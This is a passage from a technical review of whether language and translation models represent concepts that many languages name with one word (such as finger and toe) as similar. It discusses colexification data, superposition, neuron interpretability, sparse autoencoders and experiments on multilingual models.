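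The p-value of about 10⁻³³ also overstates the strength of the evidence. The test treats the pairs as independent, but each concept appears in 100 of them. If the vector for *skin* lies near the middle of the others, every pair that includes skin will have a higher cosine. Randomly reassigning the concept labels many times would give a fairer p-value. Mathewson used a similar method to compare distances between languages, but not for the colexification result. A gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

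### Colour words

Mathewson also looked at how the network arranges 11 basic colours. In 1969, the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed that languages acquire basic colour words in a fairly regular order. Words for black and white come first, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, then brown, and finally purple, pink and orange. Grey can appear at various points. A language with few colour words uses each broadly, as Vietnamese does with *xanh*.

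Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In an analysis of the average vector for each colour, the first direction put the colours almost exactly in Berlin and Kay's order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten colours. The correlation was 0.91 for words fed in alone. The second direction separated warm colours, such as red and orange, from cool ones, such as blue and green.

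The first direction has surprisingly little to do with what colours look like. Black and white are at almost the same point on it, although they look as different as two colours can. Every language has words for both, so the network seems to represent something about colour vocabulary as well as about colour.

This is weaker evidence about colexification than the test on pairs, because it involves only ten or eleven colours and does not measure whether colours that share a word are closer. Word frequency might also explain the result, since people use words like *black* and *white* more often than *purple*. When Mathewson controlled for word length, which is related to frequency, the correlation (now an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation) fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The order was already fairly clear in the first layer, which also fits an explanation based on simple properties of the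 words.

An earlier version of the paper interpreted the third direction as brightness, because a plot of a few labelled points seemed to show black, white and grey separating from the other colours. The November version rejects this interpretation because black and white have nearly the same position along that direction too.

### The missing control for relatedness

Mathewson concludes that the network's geometry encodes how likely languages are to colexify two concepts. The results also fit the simpler explanation that generally related concepts tend both to be colexified and to be close together in the network.

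Comparing pairs within the same semantic category only partly addresses this, because the eight categories are broad. Drinking, eating and flying are all actions, for example, but anyone could guess without colexification data that drinking is closer to eating than to flying.

A better test would use a measure of relatedness that is independent of both the network and CLICS, such as people's ratings of how similar two concepts are. Researchers could then compare colexified and never-colexified pairs that people rated equally similar. If the colexified pairs were no closer together in the network, we would learn nothing about the network from colexification that we couldn't learn from the ratings. If they were still closer, languages and the network would have something more specific in common than the relatedness people rate.

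The choice of raters would matter, because a shared word can make two concepts seem similar. Rubehn and List note in *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025) that Spanish speakers rate "bank" and "seat" as much more similar than speakers of other languages do, because *banco* means both "bank" and "bench". So the ratings for each pair should come from people whose language has separate words for the two concepts.

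Another of Mathewson's results suggests that relatedness matters even for pairs that are not natural candidates for sharing a word. Mathewson compared residuals, the parts of the vectors that neither the concept nor the language explains. When the network represents *man* slightly unusually in some language, it tends to represent *woman* unusually in the same way. The residuals for *man* and *woman* had an average cosine of 0.35, and those for *die* and *kill* 0.24, while those for unrelated pairs such as *tree* and *red* averaged about zero. All 15 related pairs, which included opposites such as *big* and *small*, scored higher than all 7 unrelated ones.

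Frequency could also contribute to the gap, since colexification counts in CLICS³ are higher for concepts that appear on nearly every questionnaire. If the network also gives common words more similar vectors, pairs of common concepts would be closer and more often colexified, even if their meanings were barely related. Comparing each pair's cosine with the average cosine for each of its two concepts would remove much of this effect.

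Ambiguous words probably bias the measurement in the opposite direction, at least for some pairs. The Swadesh list uses English labels, and *bark*, *lie* and *fly* all have other meanings. *Lie* here means to recline, which is why it is paired with *sleep*, but the English word can also mean a falsehood. If the network's vector for *lie* mixes the two meanings, it will be further from *sleep* than a vector for reclining alone, which would make the measured gap too small. Mathewson found that the vectors for these concepts agreed poorly across languages, and suggests using words in natural sentences instead.

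The 101 concepts are also a limitation because they include none of the moral or social concepts that matter most for AI safety, and results for skin and bark may not carry over to those concepts. A larger test could use the network described in *Crosslingual Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Languages Based on Multilingual Colexification Graphs* (2023), which contains colexifications among 1,806 concepts in 1,334 languages. A program found these colexifications in translated texts, so they contain more errors than word lists that linguists compiled by hand.

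### Vectors built from colexifications alone

Some researchers have built vectors from colexifications and tested whether these predict how people judge meaning, rather than testing whether a network's vectors predict colexification.

Rubehn and List used word lists from 329 language varieties to build a network of 1,246 concepts and 4,008 links. Two concepts are linked if they share a word, and the link is stronger if this happens in more language families. They then used several methods to turn each concept's position in the network into a vector of 128 numbers. One method takes many random walks along the links and feeds the resulting sequences of concepts to word2vec as if they were sentences. Concepts that often appear near each other on these walks get similar vectors, even if no language uses one word for both.

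They made a second set of vectors that also used partial colexifications, and compared both sets with fastText vectors learned from ordinary text. Three tests measured how well the vectors matched people's similarity ratings for 538 pairs, picked out pairs that people associate, and picked out pairs in which a word is known to have changed from one meaning to the other. Guessing would score 0 on the first test and 0.5 on the others.

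| Vectors | Similarity ratings (rank correlation) | Associations (accuracy) | Changes of meaning (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full colexifications | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Full colexifications and words contained in other words | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| fastText, average of nine languages | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| fastText, best language on each test | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The first two rows use the ProNE method, which did about as well as the random walks. The vectors from colexifications were much better than fastText at predicting similarity, but not at predicting association. This makes sense if a network mostly learns from text which things people mention together. Coffee and cup often appear in the same sentence, but they are not similar, and a language is unlikely to use one word for both.

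Partial colexifications helped because full colexifications leave out some obvious connections. Tree and bark were far apart in the vectors from full colexifications, since few languages use the same word for both. They were close together once the data included partial colexifications, where the word for one concept contains the word for another, because many languages call bark something like "tree skin".

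*Syn2Vec* (Harvill, Girju and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2022), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion about similarity. It built vectors from colexifications in BabelNet, an automatically assembled dictionary that covers 499 languages, and compared them with human ratings in nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Mandarin. The average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.65 for vectors built from all the languages, 0.52 for fastText, and 0.48 for BERT, an early language model that takes context into account. For vectors built from just one language's colexifications, it was only 0.32. Most of the improvement from adding languages came from the first 50.

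Part of this advantage may come from how BabelNet works. It groups synonyms such as *weird* and *strange* under a shared meaning, and Harvill and colleagues built each word's vector by adding up the vectors of its meanings, so synonyms get similar vectors regardless of colexification. Rubehn and List avoided this problem by excluding pairs of words that stand for the same concept, and colexification-based vectors still did better than fastText.

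Neither study tests whether networks blur colexified concepts, because vectors made from colexifications place those concepts close together by design. The studies do show that colexifications contain a lot of information about similarity in general. Any network that represents similarity reasonably well should therefore place many colexified pairs close together, even if it has nothing else in common with human vocabularies. This makes the missing control in Mathewson's study more important.

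Text and colexifications also seem to provide partly different information. When Harvill and colleagues combined their vectors with fastText, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.70. If fastText already contained everything colexifications reveal about similarity, it should have scored much higher by itself.

### Other networks

Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Aligning Alignments*, compared colexifications with vectors from both fastText and a multilingual version of BERT, but they asked how closely a word in one language matches its translation in another. One measure is the fraction of each word's meanings that the other word shares, averaged over the two words. English *rise* covers going up and what the sun does in the morning. Finnish *nousta* covers both and two further meanings, such as getting up. The words share all of the meanings of *rise* but only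 half of those of *nousta*, so the score is the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

The other way is to see whether the two words have similar neighbours in a network. Across 1,016 concepts in 16 languages, the two measures agreed only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.34, but the correlation reached 0.65 for whole areas of vocabulary, such as kinship or time. With so few languages, many concepts had no recorded colexifications, which makes the measure based on shared meanings very coarse. The weak agreement is therefore little evidence for or against colexified concepts being close together in these networks.

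No one seems to have done a study like Mathewson's on a large language model of the kind behind today's chatbots, or on a network trained only on images. The larger versions of NLLB-200, which go up to 54.5 billion parameters, are also untested. The gap might shrink in a larger network, which has more room to keep concepts apart. But if the gap reflects real similarities between the concepts, the extra room might not remove it.

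## Do colexified concepts share features inside a network?

Researchers have to break two vectors into features to tell whether they share one specific feature or overlap slightly in hundreds of general ones, because both cases can give the same cosine. The studies that do this have not compared the features with CLICS, so any answer for colexified concepts has to be inferred from other findings, mainly about how networks store features and how often they mix unrelated ones.

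### How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Researchers had already speculated about superposition when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, adding b shifts each result by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

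Suppose that three features, A, B and C, have to fit into two dimensions. One solution is to space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of these is −0.5, so each active feature changes the readings for the other two by −0.5. If every active feature has a strength of 1 and b is zero, the readings are:

| Active features | Readings for A, B and C | After ReLU |
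| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes all the interference. When two are active, each appears at half its real strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

Whether this packing is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose that each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two active features cause a total squared error of 0.5 and three cause an error of 3, so the average error is

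0.5 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

The network could instead give A and B a dimension each and leave C out. It would then make an error of 1 whenever C was active, so its average error would be *p*. If features are active 1% of the time, leaving C out causes about 66 times as much error as packing all three. If they are active half the time, leaving C out causes slightly less error.

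Packing features into shared space causes error only when they are active at the same time. Two concepts that never occur together can therefore share space without error, even if each is common. Coffee and cup often occur together, so giving them separate directions would prevent more interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. ReLU does not remove this positive interference, so it remains in the output unless a negative bias subtracts it.

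Larger networks can represent many more features with only slight overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This makes superposition a poor explanation for Mathewson's finding that colexified pairs had higher cosines than other pairs. Packing unrelated features together should mostly produce cosines that are negative or close to zero.

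### Accidental and meaningful sharing

Related concepts can share part of a network because they have a feature in common, which for finger and toe might be "digit". This meaningful sharing resembles polysemy. Unrelated concepts can also share part of a network by accident, because the network lacks the capacity to represent them separately, and this resembles homonymy.

A network can also lack the feature that would distinguish two concepts, much as Vietnamese *xanh* does not distinguish blue from green. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version of the toy network with equally important features and describes conditions in which the network stores some features in overlapping directions and drops others. If a network dropped "hand" and "foot" but kept "digit", it would represent finger and toe identically.

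Accidental sharing should not correlate with how often languages colexify two concepts. Many ways of packing unrelated features work about equally well, so retraining the same network from different starting weights could produce different pairings. Unrelated languages are similarly unlikely to develop the same homonym. Sharing based on meaning could correlate with colexification, because any network or speaker can learn what fingers and toes have in common.

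Languages tolerate words that have unrelated meanings by accident, such as *bank*, because the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Similarly, a network can tolerate overlap between two features if they are active in different contexts. This might suggest that languages and networks should combine the same unrelated things.

The comparison fails for opposites such as left and right, which languages seldom put under one word because listeners would confuse them. Any particular turn is either left or right, so both features would seldom be active at once, and a network could represent them as opposite directions along one line. Packed features still have different directions, whereas the two meanings of *bank* have exactly the same form, so listeners have only the context to tell them apart.

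The causes differ too. Training favours packings that reduce a network's errors, but the sound changes that produce homonyms are mostly accidents of history.

### How often neurons mix unrelated concepts

A neuron is a network unit that outputs a single number. If accidental sharing were common, many neurons would respond to unrelated things, and for years they seemed to. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

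Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped establish the older view, now thinks it was mostly wrong. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that he attributes the cat-and-car neuron's response to a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts. If so, the two concepts share a meaningful feature. But a shared feature isn't enough to predict colexification, since a language is unlikely to use one word for cats and cars because of a V shape.

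In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons mainly to flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable at first. After Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the network's size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks did not start combining unrelated things. If this is typical, networks merge related concepts when they are short of room, so their sharing is more like polysemy than homonymy.

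For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, so the difference between their results does not show how much networks have changed.

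The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these responses as part of the same job gives a higher figure. Cammarata makes this point and warns against treating the number as precise.

Cammarata describes neurons that come to detect new things in small steps, much as words gain new meanings. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Unlike most changes in a word's meaning, the step from "iy" to "diy" depends on spelling, so a neuron that changes in this way could come to respond to several concepts that no language would put under one word.

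The essay drew criticism as well as praise. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, because knowing what most neurons respond to is much easier than knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

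Shone and Dunlap (2026) later tested individual neurons more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When a fact depended on many neurons, those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

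One of their examples bears directly on colexification. A neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds the name *John* both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron combines a hacking tool and an evangelist if judged by what activates it, but its output has the single function of producing the word *John*.

A neuron that helps produce the Spanish word *dedo*, which means both "finger" and "toe", could respond to both meanings without the model confusing them. Such neurons would group meanings according to the vocabulary of the language the model is writing. To test whether the concepts themselves share features, researchers would have to use a language with separate words for the two meanings, or look at layers where the model has not yet chosen a word.

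In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a follow-up to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activity by which other parts of the network drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. When the comparison was with random text, another model given the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage.

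They also found neurons that really mix concepts, and some cases are hard to classify. One neuron for Colorado occasionally acts as a neuron for tornadoes. The pairing alone doesn't show whether this happens because Colorado has tornadoes, because the words are spelled similarly, or by accident.

Work outside Goodfire supports part of this picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders can. But sparsity means only that few units matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, needed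 about twenty times as many as the smallest. That makes large models harder to trace, but it doesn't show that their neurons mix unrelated concepts.

Together, the findings suggest that accidental sharing within neurons is less common than researchers believed a few years ago, but they do not rule out superposition elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition only requires more features than dimensions, and that it can occur in vectors that have no meaningful individual neurons, such as the vectors that pass from layer to layer and the encoder outputs that Mathewson compared. A network could have neurons that are easy to understand and still pack many features into these vectors.

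### When one feature becomes two

Researchers who want to find features in such vectors often use a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature, which cannot be negative. The number of features, M, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the directions and strengths to make this total as small as possible:

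|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation, x̂. The second term penalises the strengths, with weight λ, so most of them end up at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Whether finger and toe share a feature can depend on the size of the learned set of features. In the toy network from earlier, finger is at (4, 3) and toe is at (3, 4). If λ is small and the set has room for only one feature for both concepts, the best direction lies halfway between them. Finger and toe then share that feature, which reconstructs both as about (3.5, 3.5), with a squared error of about 0.5 each.

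If the autoencoder has room for two features, one can point straight at finger and the other at toe. Both reconstructions are then almost perfect, and the concepts share no features. With room for three, the autoencoder could keep a shared "digit" feature and add small ones for "hand" and "foot". That would be just as accurate, but the feature strengths for each concept would add up to about 5.7 instead of 5, so the penalty favours separate features for finger and toe.

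This is feature splitting, in which a larger set replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. The network hasn't changed, and the cosine between finger and toe is still 0.96. But a researcher who counts shared features would conclude that the two concepts share all their features in the first case and none in the second.

A study of colexification could get around this by training feature sets of several sizes and recording the size at which each pair of concepts splits into separate features. If networks tend to blur colexified concepts, finger and toe should split only at larger sizes than matched pairs such as toe and knee. The researchers would also need to compare the directions of the split features, since separate "finger" and "toe" features can point in almost the same direction.

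Whether two concepts share a neuron can also depend on the size of the network. In Cammarata's image networks, two kinds of car share a neuron in a small network and have separate neurons in a large one. Any claim that two concepts share a feature should therefore specify the size of the network as well as the size of the learned set.

### Separating the meanings of one word

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders assign different features to different meanings of an English word. The tests used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and 1,112 pairs of sentences that each contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as in astronauts walking in outer *space* and the *space*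 between someone's teeth.

For each sentence, the researchers checked which feature was most active for the word. In a good autoencoder, this should be the same feature when the word's meaning is the same and a different one when the meaning differs. When *space* meant outer space, the top feature pushed the model towards words such as *flight* and *gravity*, and when it meant the gap between teeth, the top feature pushed it towards words such as *layout* and *occupied*.

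Accuracy improved as the learned set grew, but levelled off at around 64 times the width of the layer, or about 49,000 features. This may be partly because a very large set might divide "gap" into several features, so that two sentences about gaps would no longer match. Minegishi and colleagues also tested an autoencoder that activates features at random. It was as good as possible at giving different meanings different features, because it almost never chose the same feature twice. Since it would score well on a test of separation alone, they recommend measures that also count whether the same meaning gets the same feature.

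Deeper layers separated meanings better, with an improvement around the sixth of 12 layers. This makes sense because the model starts with the same vector for *space* in every sentence and then uses context to distinguish its meanings. A study of colexification could therefore find more shared features in early layers than in later ones, especially for concepts that share a word in the input language.

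The experiment tests whether the model separates two meanings that share an English word. A test on *finger* and *toe*, which are separate words in English, would instead check whether the model represents them with shared features. The experiment's success shows that a model can resolve some of the ambiguity in its input, but it provides little evidence about whether concepts with separate English words share features because other languages colexify them.

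The overall scores also combine two kinds of words. Some are homonyms, whose unrelated meanings share a form by historical accident, such as *ball* for a dance or a toy. Others are polysemous words, whose meanings are related, such as *save* for money or computer files. If only related meanings share features, the autoencoder should separate the two uses of *save* less well than the two meanings of *ball*. Scoring the two groups separately would be an easy way to check. Repeating the test on a newer model would also be useful, since GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the most active feature does not always relate to the word's meaning.

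### Moving concepts between languages

If a network had separate features for each language, the colexifications of one language would have little effect on how it handles another. Researchers can test whether languages share features by changing the network's vectors and observing what it writes. This gives stronger evidence than finding that translated words have similar vectors.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) did this with EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model trained mainly on European languages. In one example, they prompted the model to translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian, and averaged the vectors it computed for that word. They then asked it to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replaced that word's vectors with the average. The model wrote *moulin*,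 the French word for "mill", although none of the earlier prompts had involved French.

They repeated this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points during training. From early in training, for most pairs of languages, the model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it translated the same concept normally. The model must therefore store much of a noun's meaning in a form it can use for several languages.

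The averaging also changed how the model translated words with several meanings. French *avocat* can mean "avocado" or "attorney", and the model sometimes translated it as *avocado* when the test expected *attorney*. When Körner and colleagues inserted the average for "attorney" from other languages, the model wrote *attorney*. Few languages use one word for both meanings, so the average contained little of the "avocado" meaning.

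By the same logic, averaging should help less with colexifications that recur in many languages. French *femme* and Spanish *mujer* can each mean "woman" or "wife". If most of the languages in an average used one word for both, the average might remain ambiguous. Körner and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could use CLICS to count how many of the model's languages colexify each pair, then check whether inserting the average resolves the ambiguity less often for pairs with higher counts.

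Their method also cannot identify the features involved, because it replaces entire vectors. The inserted vectors for "mill" might contain one feature for mills or many that also apply to factories and windmills.

The features that languages share may favor some languages over others. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used steering vectors to study four larger language models. A steering vector for love, for example, is the model's vector for "love" minus its vector for "hate". Adding it to the model's vectors during writing makes the model more likely to write about love. Steering vectors made from English text worked in the other languages, generally better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

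Schut and colleagues also decoded the models' intermediate vectors into words. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared in these vectors ranged from 41% in the most multilingual model to 71% in the least multilingual. This suggests that English distinctions influence how the models represent other languages. A model might represent finger and toe separately, as English does, even when it is about to write *dedo* for either in Spanish. The shared features of a mostly English model could therefore match CLICS poorly, since English is only one of the thousands of languages CLICS counts.

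Researchers could study individual features with the method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which replaces parts of a language model with more interpretable features and maps how these influence each other and the output. They could trace the model's responses to matching sentences about a broken finger and a broken toe, and find the features that appear in both maps but not in the map for a broken knee. They could then turn those features off in the original model. If its answers got worse for fingers and toes but not for knees, that would be direct evidence of a feature specific to the colexified pair.

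## Did the networks simply copy the words they read?

A network that represents finger and toe as similar might have learned this from facts about fingers and toes, or just from the word *dedo*. Shared words can have this effect, as Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues showed in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (2026). They built a network that imitates 12 areas of the human brain and exposed it to two shades of blue and two of green, without any words. They then made two copies of the network. One learned a single word for both blues, as in English, and the other learned separate words for light and dark blue, as in Russian. As a control, both copies learned a single word for the two greens.

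After this training, the distance between the network's responses to the two blues was 7.9 in the English copy and 11.9 in the Russian one. The distance between the greens was about 7.1 in both. Much of the difference for blue probably comes from the words, because each colour now also activated the neurons for its name. In the visual areas alone, the distance between the blues was 7.3 before the network learned any words. Learning a shared word reduced it to 7.0, and learning separate words raised it to 7.6. This is direct evidence of copying, but it comes from a small simulation with only four colours.

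In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) replaced pairs of words in recipes and children's stories with single invented words, then trained small language models from scratch on the altered text. *Papango* stood for both mango and papaya, and *structalade* for both structure and marmalade. The models used context to separate the two meanings of words like *structalade*, but kept one broad representation for words like *papango*.

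Mathewson's results don't rule out copying. In the translation model, pairs of concepts that share a word in only one language family were hardly closer than pairs that never do. Copying would have pulled these accidental pairs together if a shared word were enough to do so. But in the models that Regneri and colleagues trained, a shared word kept two meanings together only if they were already alike. Copying could therefore produce much the same pattern as similarities in the world. As noted earlier, the check in which Mathewson left out languages with one word for both concepts doesn't rule out copying either.

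To separate the two explanations, researchers need tests for which they make different predictions:

| Test | Prediction if the network only copied | Prediction if the similarity comes from the world | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use pairs that share no word in the training text | No special closeness | Closeness | Knowing what the training text contained |
| Train matched models with and without a language that colexifies the pair | Closer only with that language | Equally close in both | Cost, which limits the models' size |
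| Give familiar words new senses | Sensible and senseless ones equally unexpected | Sensible ones less unexpected | Models may copy patterns from other words |
| Train on images alone | No special closeness | Closeness | Many concepts are hard to photograph |

Researchers have tried versions of all four, although mostly to answer other questions.

### Pairs that French keeps apart

*Grounded conceptual relations without linguistic experience in human MEG* (Gao, Licata and colleagues, 2026) used CLICS to find pairs of concepts, such as hair and feather, that share a word in several unrelated languages but not in French or the other major Indo-European languages. The study is a conference poster, and its abstract gives few numbers.

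The researchers wrote French sentences that could end with the expected word, the word for the other concept in the pair, or an unrelated word. An English equivalent might be "She combed her …", followed by *hair*, *feathers* or *ladder*. They then measured how unexpected each ending was for 25 language models released between 2018 and 2024.

The usual measure of this is surprisal. A language model assigns a probability, *p*, to each word that could come next, and the word's surprisal is

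surprisal = −log₂ *p*

Suppose a model gives *hair* a probability of 1/2, *feathers* 1/1,024 and *ladder* 1/65,536. Their surprisals are 1, 10 and 16 bits. Each extra bit means the word is half as likely, so *feathers*, at 6 bits less than *ladder*, is 64 times as likely.

Older models gave similarly high surprisals to all three kinds of ending. In newer models, average surprisal was lowest for the expected word, higher for the colexifiable word and highest for the unrelated word. This order was closer to people's ratings of how plausible the sentences were.

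Gao and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of 25 native French speakers as they read the sentences, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The responses to colexifiable and unrelated words differed mainly late, roughly 600 to 830 milliseconds into processing the word. In about half of the readers, however, the responses to colexifiable words (such as *feathers*) and unrelated words (such as *ladder*) were more similar to each other than either was to the response to the expected word (*hair*). The newer language models matched this pattern best.

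Gao and colleagues conclude that language models can partly recover relations between concepts without direct experience of the world. Their study is one of the few direct tests of colexification in recent language models, but its comparison is too easy. Feathers are much more closely related to hair than ladders are, so general relatedness could explain the order of the surprisals. A better third ending would be a word such as *fingernails*, which also grow from the body and need grooming but are less likely to share a word with hair.

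The models may also have read words that cover both concepts. Gao and colleagues say the pairs don't share a word in the models' training text, but they chose the pairs by checking the major Indo-European languages. Indonesian *bulu* and Vietnamese *lông* each cover both feathers and body hair, and the web has plenty of text in both languages. Copying could explain why the newer models did better if they had read more languages than the older ones. A better command of French could also explain it. Comparing two equally capable models, one trained only on French and the other on many languages, would help distinguish these explanations.

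### Adding a second language

Indonesian text can affect how a model handles French only if learning one language changes the concepts the model uses in another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested for this influence in 40 language models with 310 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. All had the same design and training method. Some learned only English, while others also learned Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

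Vectors from two separately trained models can't be compared directly. In the toy network from earlier, finger was at (4, 3) and toe at (3, 4). Another training run might put them at (−3, 4) and (−4, 3), which is the same arrangement after a quarter turn. The cosine between finger and toe is still 0.96, but the cosine between finger's vectors from the two runs is 0, as if they had nothing in common.

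Mukherjee and colleagues therefore aligned each pair of models first. They took the vectors for 3,000 common English words from both models, X and Y, and found the matrix W that makes

|XW − Y|

as small as possible, subject to WᵀW = I. This condition allows W to rotate or reflect the vectors, but not to stretch them, so all distances and angles within each model stay the same.

They then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. In each model, they drew a line between the two ends of each contrast and measured how far along it each concept fell. For example, a model that had also learned Chinese might place *wedding dress* further towards red. The disagreement between two models is the average difference between these positions.

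Even two English-only models disagree, because each starts training from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models from each result to get an excess. An excess above zero means that the bilingual and English-only models differed by more than two English-only models usually do.

A bilingual model cannot match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training, so they made each comparison separately. They also did each one twice, first with the same English documents for both models and then with different ones:

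| What the two models had in common | English documents | Seed baseline | Median excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

With eight languages, this makes 32 comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues report an excess in all of them, although some of the estimates are very uncertain. The excess was almost zero in the vectors the models start from, largest on average in the middle layers, and smaller again in the final layers.

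The effect is consistent but small. Adding a second language changed the positions of English concepts only slightly more than retraining with a different random seed did. The median excess was 7–17% of that seed baseline. The baseline comes from three pairs of English-only models, and each bilingual condition had only one run.

Neither comparison completely isolates the effect of the second language. When the two models had read the same amount of English, the bilingual model had trained for twice as long. When their total training was equal, the bilingual model had read half as much English. Either difference could explain part of the excess in its comparison. Training the English-only model further on something other than a human language, such as computer code, would be a useful additional control.

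Many of the 1,000 concepts concerned culture, such as religion, food and customs, but the effect also appeared for 100 basic physical words, including names of body parts. Their average excess was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. This is relevant because most colexification data concern physical words like these.

*Double Trouble* is direct evidence that a model's training languages affect where it places English concepts. It doesn't show that colexification causes the shift, because the languages also differ in which words tend to occur together, and a model that learns two languages may have to fit more meanings into the same parameters.

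The same models could provide a better test. Bulgarian and Ukrainian each use one word for both finger and toe, while German and Dutch use two. If models copy colexifications, English *finger* and *toe* should be closer together in the models that also learned Bulgarian or Ukrainian than in those that also learned German or Dutch. Random variation could easily hide the effect for a single pair, so researchers would need to average over many pairs that some of the eight languages colexify and others do not.

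### New senses for familiar words

A model can't have copied a sense that nobody has used before. Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025), in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, measured surprisal for 190 English sentences that psycholinguists had written for an earlier experiment. The sentences used words in three ways:

- **Existing senses**, such as the *tongue* of a shoe.
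- **New senses that follow a pattern**, such as the *knee* of a chair. English already uses *leg*, *head* and *wing* for parts of objects.
- **Nonsense**, such as the *curry* of a controller. English has no pattern of naming parts of objects after food.

People had rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for acceptability. The rank correlation between these ratings and surprisal was −0.78 for RoBERTa-large, a model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, and −0.65 for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations are negative because the models assigned lower surprisal to the senses that people found more acceptable. Both models distinguished all three groups, as the human raters did.

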